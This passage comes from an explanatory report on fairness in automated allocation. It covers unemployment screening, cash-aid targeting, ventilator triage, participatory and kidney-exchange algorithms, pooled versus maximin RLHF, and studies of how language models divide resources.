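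They also tested the idea on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed but explained only 15 per cent of the variation, which is typical of predictions about people's lives. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, Germany's legal threshold for long-term unemployment. Screening about 10 per cent of jobseekers found 28 per cent of these cases, and screening about 25 per cent found 56 per cent. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40 per cent of jobseekers.

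The researchers also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. It reduced the share found by only 1 to 8 per cent, and caseworkers could easily explain it to a jobseeker. Gabriel would count that as a significant advantage, because he thinks citizens are entitled to understand and debate the systems that shape their lives. An agency could use the money it saves by not using a complex model to screen more people.

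These results depend on the assumption that screening someone who turns out not to be in need does no harm. That is reasonable if screening means a conversation with a job counsellor. But in Eubanks's account, extra attention from an agency can mean suspicion, and then wider screening places that burden on more people. Mistakes also matter when screening leads straight to a payment. In the last row of the table, 262 of the 400 people screened are not among the worst-off fifth, and any money they receive cannot go to the 62 people in that fifth whom the agency missed.

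### Should cash go to the poorest or to those who gain most?

An agency that can identify the poorest people may still do more good by helping others. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a charity's cash programme in Kenya. Such programmes often choose recipients with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from easily observed characteristics. The researchers used machine learning to build tests that predicted both how deprived a household was and how much it would gain from the money.

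According to a project summary also called *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, the charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to households in 653 villages it had chosen at random. The data came from almost 5,000 households, and the outcomes included consumption, food security, income and assets.

Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". In the welfare functions described earlier, the parameter a represents how redistributive those preferences are. Suppose one household has half as much as another and would gain 1 unit from a payment, while the other would gain 3. If these gains are small compared with what the households already have, the payment should go to the poorer household only when 2^a is greater than 3, that is, when a exceeds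 about 1.6. Maximin would choose the poorer household even if the other would gain a hundred times as much.

The study is good evidence against ignoring benefit altogether, but it doesn't show that aid should go to whoever gains most. The researchers compared only households that had already met the charity's conditions for help. Benefit is also harder to predict than poverty, because nobody can observe how the same household would have done without the payment. In an earlier version of the paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) warned that a planner with simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions. An agency without good evidence on who gains most would be safer giving priority to the poorest, because it can at least check whether they are poor.

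### Ventilators in the pandemic

The case for prioritizing the people who would benefit most is stronger in intensive care than in welfare. A poor household gets something from a cash payment even if another household would have gained more, but a ventilator may achieve nothing for a patient who dies anyway. When hospitals feared running out of ventilators and beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and hospitals had guidelines that put the patients most likely to benefit first. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* (Badalov, Blackler and colleagues, 2022) reviews these guidelines, many of which relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a score of how badly a patient's organs are failing. The score is a simple formula that needs no AI, but a hospital that automated triage would also have to choose between prioritizing the patients most likely to benefit and prioritizing the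 worst-off.

In the "double jeopardy" of the title, poverty, bad housing and limited access to doctors first give people in disadvantaged groups more chronic illness, which then lowers their priority for treatment because it reduces their chance of survival. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, so a guideline based on survival reverses the usual order just when disadvantaged patients are most exposed.

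American figures from November 2021, reported by Badalov and colleagues, put the death rate from COVID-19 at 2.4 times the white rate among Native Americans, 2.3 times among Hispanic Americans and 1.9 times among Black Americans. These figures show a severe inequality, but not that triage scores caused it. Hospitals largely did not put their crisis guidelines into effect, as Badalov and colleagues note, and many doctors had to rely on their own judgement. Much of the gap also opened before any doctor could have applied a score. Black Americans caught the virus at 1.1 times the rate of white Americans but entered hospital at 2.8 times the rate. The case against the scores is therefore mainly a prediction about what they would do if hospitals used them.

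Some states had already changed their rules. Colorado, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania chose not to exclude any category of patient outright, because of the risk of discrimination. Alabama dropped a policy that had limited ventilators for people with severe intellectual disabilities, advanced dementia or severe brain injuries, but did not replace it.

Other proposals would change the ranking itself. Badalov and colleagues describe a "give back" score, which adjusts a patient's priority for race, low income and living in a disadvantaged area. In their example, the adjustment makes an otherwise ineligible 45-year-old Black man eligible for intensive care. Another proposal is a lottery that ignores prognosis. A hospital could combine the two by giving patients from deprived areas better odds.

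The number of lives lost by prioritizing the worst-off depends on how much patients' chances of survival differ. Suppose 100 patients will die without a ventilator and only 50 ventilators are available. Half the patients come from deprived areas and have a 50 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator, and the other half have a 70 per cent chance.

| Rule | Ventilators (deprived areas / others) | Expected survivors (deprived areas / others) | Total |
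|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival first | 0 / 50 | 0 / 35 | 35 |
| Equal lottery | 25 / 25 | 12.5 / 17.5 | 30 |
| Weighted lottery | 30 / 20 | 15 / 14 | 29 |

Ranking by survival saves the most people but nobody from the deprived areas. An equal lottery saves five fewer people. A lottery weighted towards the deprived areas saves six fewer, but gives the two groups almost the same chance of surviving, 30 per cent and 28 per cent. Even a strong prioritarian might hesitate to give up six lives in 35 to bring the groups this close, particularly since a person's address is a crude guide to disadvantage. The weighting would favour a rich patient from a poor area over a poor patient from a rich one.

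If the survival chances were 68 and 70 per cent, however, ranking by survival would still give every ventilator to the second group, while an equal lottery would save only half a life fewer on average. No triage score is accurate enough to justify treating patients so differently because of a two-point gap. Badalov and colleagues mention using marginalized status to break ties between patients with close scores. A hospital's case for favouring the disadvantaged is strongest here, because doing so would reduce expected survival very little.

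## Combining people's conflicting preferences in one AI system

A hospital or charity that wants to favour disadvantaged people has to decide by how much. It can ask people and turn their answers into a rule. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a single model on the preferences of many people who disagree.

### Rules learned from the public

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. Its dispatchers chose who received each donation, and a fifth of the recipient organizations ended up with 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had 23 participants design an algorithm to recommend recipients. Three worked for the charity, eight came from recipient organizations such as food pantries, six were volunteer drivers and six were donors. The people who eat the food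 had no direct say. *WeBuildAI* explains that they knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them.

The participants' answers became a rule in three steps:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organizations should get a donation. The organizations differed in travel time, size, recent donations, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in their neighbourhoods.
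2. A program worked out how much weight the participant's choices gave to each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule of their own and then picked whichever version fitted their views better.
3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the organizations. With m organizations, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on, and the highest totals become the recommendations.

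The researchers weighted the votes by averaging the participants' own suggestions, which gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. One employee's vote counted about five times as much as one recipient organization's, because the staff's share was split among fewer voters.

All the groups favoured poorer neighbourhoods, but the staff cared more about travel time and how long an organization had waited since its last donation. People's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One employee wrote a scoring rule that favoured low incomes and high poverty, but when she chose between pairs of options, she favoured short journeys. She picked the version based on those paired choices to represent her.

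*WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm's choices with the dispatchers' on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Share going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

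The algorithm spread donations much more evenly but moved them only modestly towards poorer areas. It also shortened the journeys, probably because the dispatchers tended to pick organizations they remembered from recent deliveries. Since the algorithm did better on both need and distance, the comparison does not show how much extra driving the participants would have accepted to reach poorer people.

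In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the best set of swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break ties between sets that would each produce the largest possible number of transplants. They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which facts about patients ought to count. The most common answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

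The researchers turned these answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which people choose a patient with score p over one with score q in p / (p + q) of comparisons. The young, healthy, light drinker got 1, the same patient with cancer 0.24, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. These scores reflect how often people chose each patient, so they don't mean that saving the first patient matters four times as much as saving the second.

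In simulations, about 62 per cent of patients found a match, with or without the scores. But with the scores, the top-ranked patients matched nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

Need received very little weight here. None of the three attributes measures how urgently a patient needs a kidney or how poor they are, and because the weights only break ties, the system never gives up a transplant to help someone worse off. Favouring a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old fits prioritarianism applied to whole lives, since the 70-year-old has had 40 more years, but favouring the patient who has not had cancer helps the one who is better off. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and say that doctors, patients and donors should help set them.

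### Do people give the same answers twice?

Both projects assume that participants' answers reflect settled views. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, answers rarely changed when almost everyone agreed on the right patient. In three contested cases, 12 to 14 per cent of answers went against the person's own usual choice. Only five people were perfectly consistent. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that broke their pattern, and they were least consistent when their other answers suggested they found the choice close.

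Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same among 404 people, who changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. A designer would want to follow considered changes of mind and ignore lapses, but cannot tell them apart from a list of choices.

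Random wavering matters less when a rule pools hundreds of people's answers, as the kidney scores do, because much of it cancels out. It matters more in the food algorithm, where three employees hold almost half the votes.

### Why one reward model averages over groups

Pooling creates another problem when people really disagree. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up to the kidney study, points out that a single set of scores treats all respondents as having the same preferences, though their preferences varied greatly.

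Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can do the same to a language model's users. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r. The predicted chance that someone prefers response A to response B is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

which is the Bradley–Terry model again, with p = e^r. The developers then train the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

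Suppose 80 per cent of the people giving feedback prefer A nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent prefer B nine times in ten. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the time. A single reward model therefore scores A higher, and training pushes the language model towards A even for the people who usually prefer B.

This is close to the utilitarian rule, but the comparisons record only which response people prefer, not how much is at stake for them. If each person in the majority gains 1 from A and each person in the minority loses 10, B can have the larger total benefit, but the reward model still scores A higher.

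Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower limit on what a group loses by sharing a model instead of having one trained for it alone. In simplified form,

loss ≥ K × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population giving feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and K collects technical constants. The limit rises as the group shrinks, but only so far. Going from half the population to one-eleventh raises it by about 80 per cent, and it can never reach twice its value for a group that makes up half. A group's distinctiveness can therefore matter more than its size.

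In their experiment, size had an abrupt effect. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted which response each group preferred.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so even at a 2:1 ratio the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance, and at 10:1 it more often than not gave the higher reward to the response they liked less.

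### Training towards the least satisfied group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy was to apply maximin to the groups. Their method looks for the language model π that maximizes

min over groups u of F_u(π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

F_u(π) is the average score that group u's own reward model gives to π's responses. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, and β sets its strength. Training has two stages:

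1. Nobody needs to label the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle.
2. The method then calculates every group's average score, finds the group with the lowest, and trains the language model a little towards that group's preferences. It repeats this many times, and the lowest group can change from one round to the next.

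The next table gives, for each of two groups, the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model's response beat that of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, by that group's standards.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

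On the first dataset, maximin raised the second group's result from 45.1 to 60.0 per cent. This comparison is probably too generous, because the maximin version seems to have learned from groups of equal size. Compared with the version trained on equal groups (1:1), maximin raised the lower of the two groups' results by about 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points on the three datasets. The test used only 50 prompts, so a single response changes a result by about two points. OpenAI's GPT-4 also simulated the people giving feedback and judged the responses, so no real minority took part.

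The experiment also did not test whether maximin is better than maximizing the total. Both groups did better under maximin than under the 1:1 version on all three datasets, so a utilitarian would have preferred maximin too. The improvement may come just from giving each group its own reward model. A smaller experiment, in which 80 per cent of simulated users wanted cheerful film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, has the same limitation, since a review can easily be both.

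### The total, the minimum and the options between them

There is a serious argument for adding up the groups' utilities instead. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both choose between risky options in line with the standard axioms of expected utility, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Many economists accept these assumptions. Treating everyone alike then makes the weights equal.

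Maximin breaks one of these axioms, which says that tossing a coin between two equally good options cannot be better than choosing one of them. Suppose one style of answer gives the first group 1 and the second group 0, and another style does the reverse. Maximin scores each style at 0. But a model that picks a style at random gives both groups 0.5 on average, so maximin ranks the random choice above either style. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer than giving one side everything, and for them the example counts against the axiom.

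A more practical objection is that a tiny group can determine the result. Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to one group and 10 per cent to another, and a developer can release one of three models. The figures are the percentage of each model's answers that each group prefers to an older model's.

| Model | Large group | Small group | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 30 | 75 |
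| Y | 70 | 55 | 68.5 |
| Z | 58 | 57 | 57.9 |

Maximizing the average selects X, which serves the small group worse than the older model did. Maximin selects Z, which scores 12 points lower than Y for 90% of users and two points higher for the rest. Maximin would select Z even if the small group were one user in a thousand, or if the group wanted abuse directed at somebody else. If no answer could satisfy a group, training would prioritize that group permanently.

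Y is the obvious compromise. Setting a floor of 50 for each group selects it, and so does applying the welfare-function family to every user's figure with the parameter a between about 2.1 and 46. A more recent proposal, *Who Should We Listen to More?*, applies such a function to individual people, so it doesn't need to sort them into groups.

All of these rules require the developer to compare satisfaction across groups, and reward models are a poor basis for this. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because only the differences between scores matter. But the group now looks more satisfied, so a developer using maximin may prioritize another group. Summing the groups' scores would rank the candidate AI models the same way after this shift, but the ranking would still depend on the scale of each group's scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the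 size of a score difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, so a group that always prefers short answers can look as if it has more at stake than a group divided over medical advice.

In many disagreements about style, a developer can avoid choosing between people's preferences by giving each group its own model or letting users set their own preferences. That doesn't work when the system allocates something scarce, such as donor kidneys, because a kidney given to one patient can't go to another.

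The least satisfied group also may not be the poorest, just as a speech recognizer may fail to understand a rich person's accent. People who cannot afford the service give no feedback, so they aren't represented in the data as a group at all. To help people who are badly off in life, a developer would need to know who they are and what would benefit them, much as a welfare agency does.

### How language models allocate when asked

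Researchers have also tested what language models do when someone simply asks them to divide something up. The newest models in these tests are from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Shi and colleagues had 20 models distribute tasks among smaller models, and scored each of the 20 by multiplying its equality score by its return. The best model scored 30.1. A simple rule of giving each task to the recipient with the fewest so far scored 36.5, and random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. Equality here meant an equal number of tasks, so the test provides little evidence about giving priority to recipients who start with less.

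The allocations were also easy to shift. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Prompts that threatened a penalty for inequality raised the average score of ten models by 0.08 but lowered the return.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with people who had solved the same problems in an earlier study. Each problem involved dividing a few objects, sometimes with money, among people who valued them differently. People often chose the division that left everyone equally satisfied, but the models almost never did. In one problem, about a third of people chose it, compared with one of the models' 400 responses. The models more often found efficient divisions, or ones in which nobody would prefer another person's share. Helping the worst-off person as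 much as possible was at most a secondary consideration.

Part of the difference came from how hard the task was. The models tended to hand out objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equality. When the models could pick from a list of finished divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did too, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never did.

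Choosing equality differs from prioritizing the worst-off. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, the equal division gives two people 35 each, while the maximin division gives them 45 and 65. Choosing the equal division is levelling down, because both people get less than they would under maximin.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI models which of two patients should receive a kidney. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed over patients with children or other dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred those with fewer. Their answers also varied much less than people's. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of answers from the models in that comparison. When the researchers offered a coin toss as an option, the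 models rarely chose it. Further training on a small number of human decisions made them choose it more often, but did not fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

This lack of variety would matter if many hospitals consulted the same model. Where doctors are split 60 to 40 over which of two kinds of patient should get a kidney, both kinds now get some. A model that always gives the same answer would send all the kidneys to one kind.
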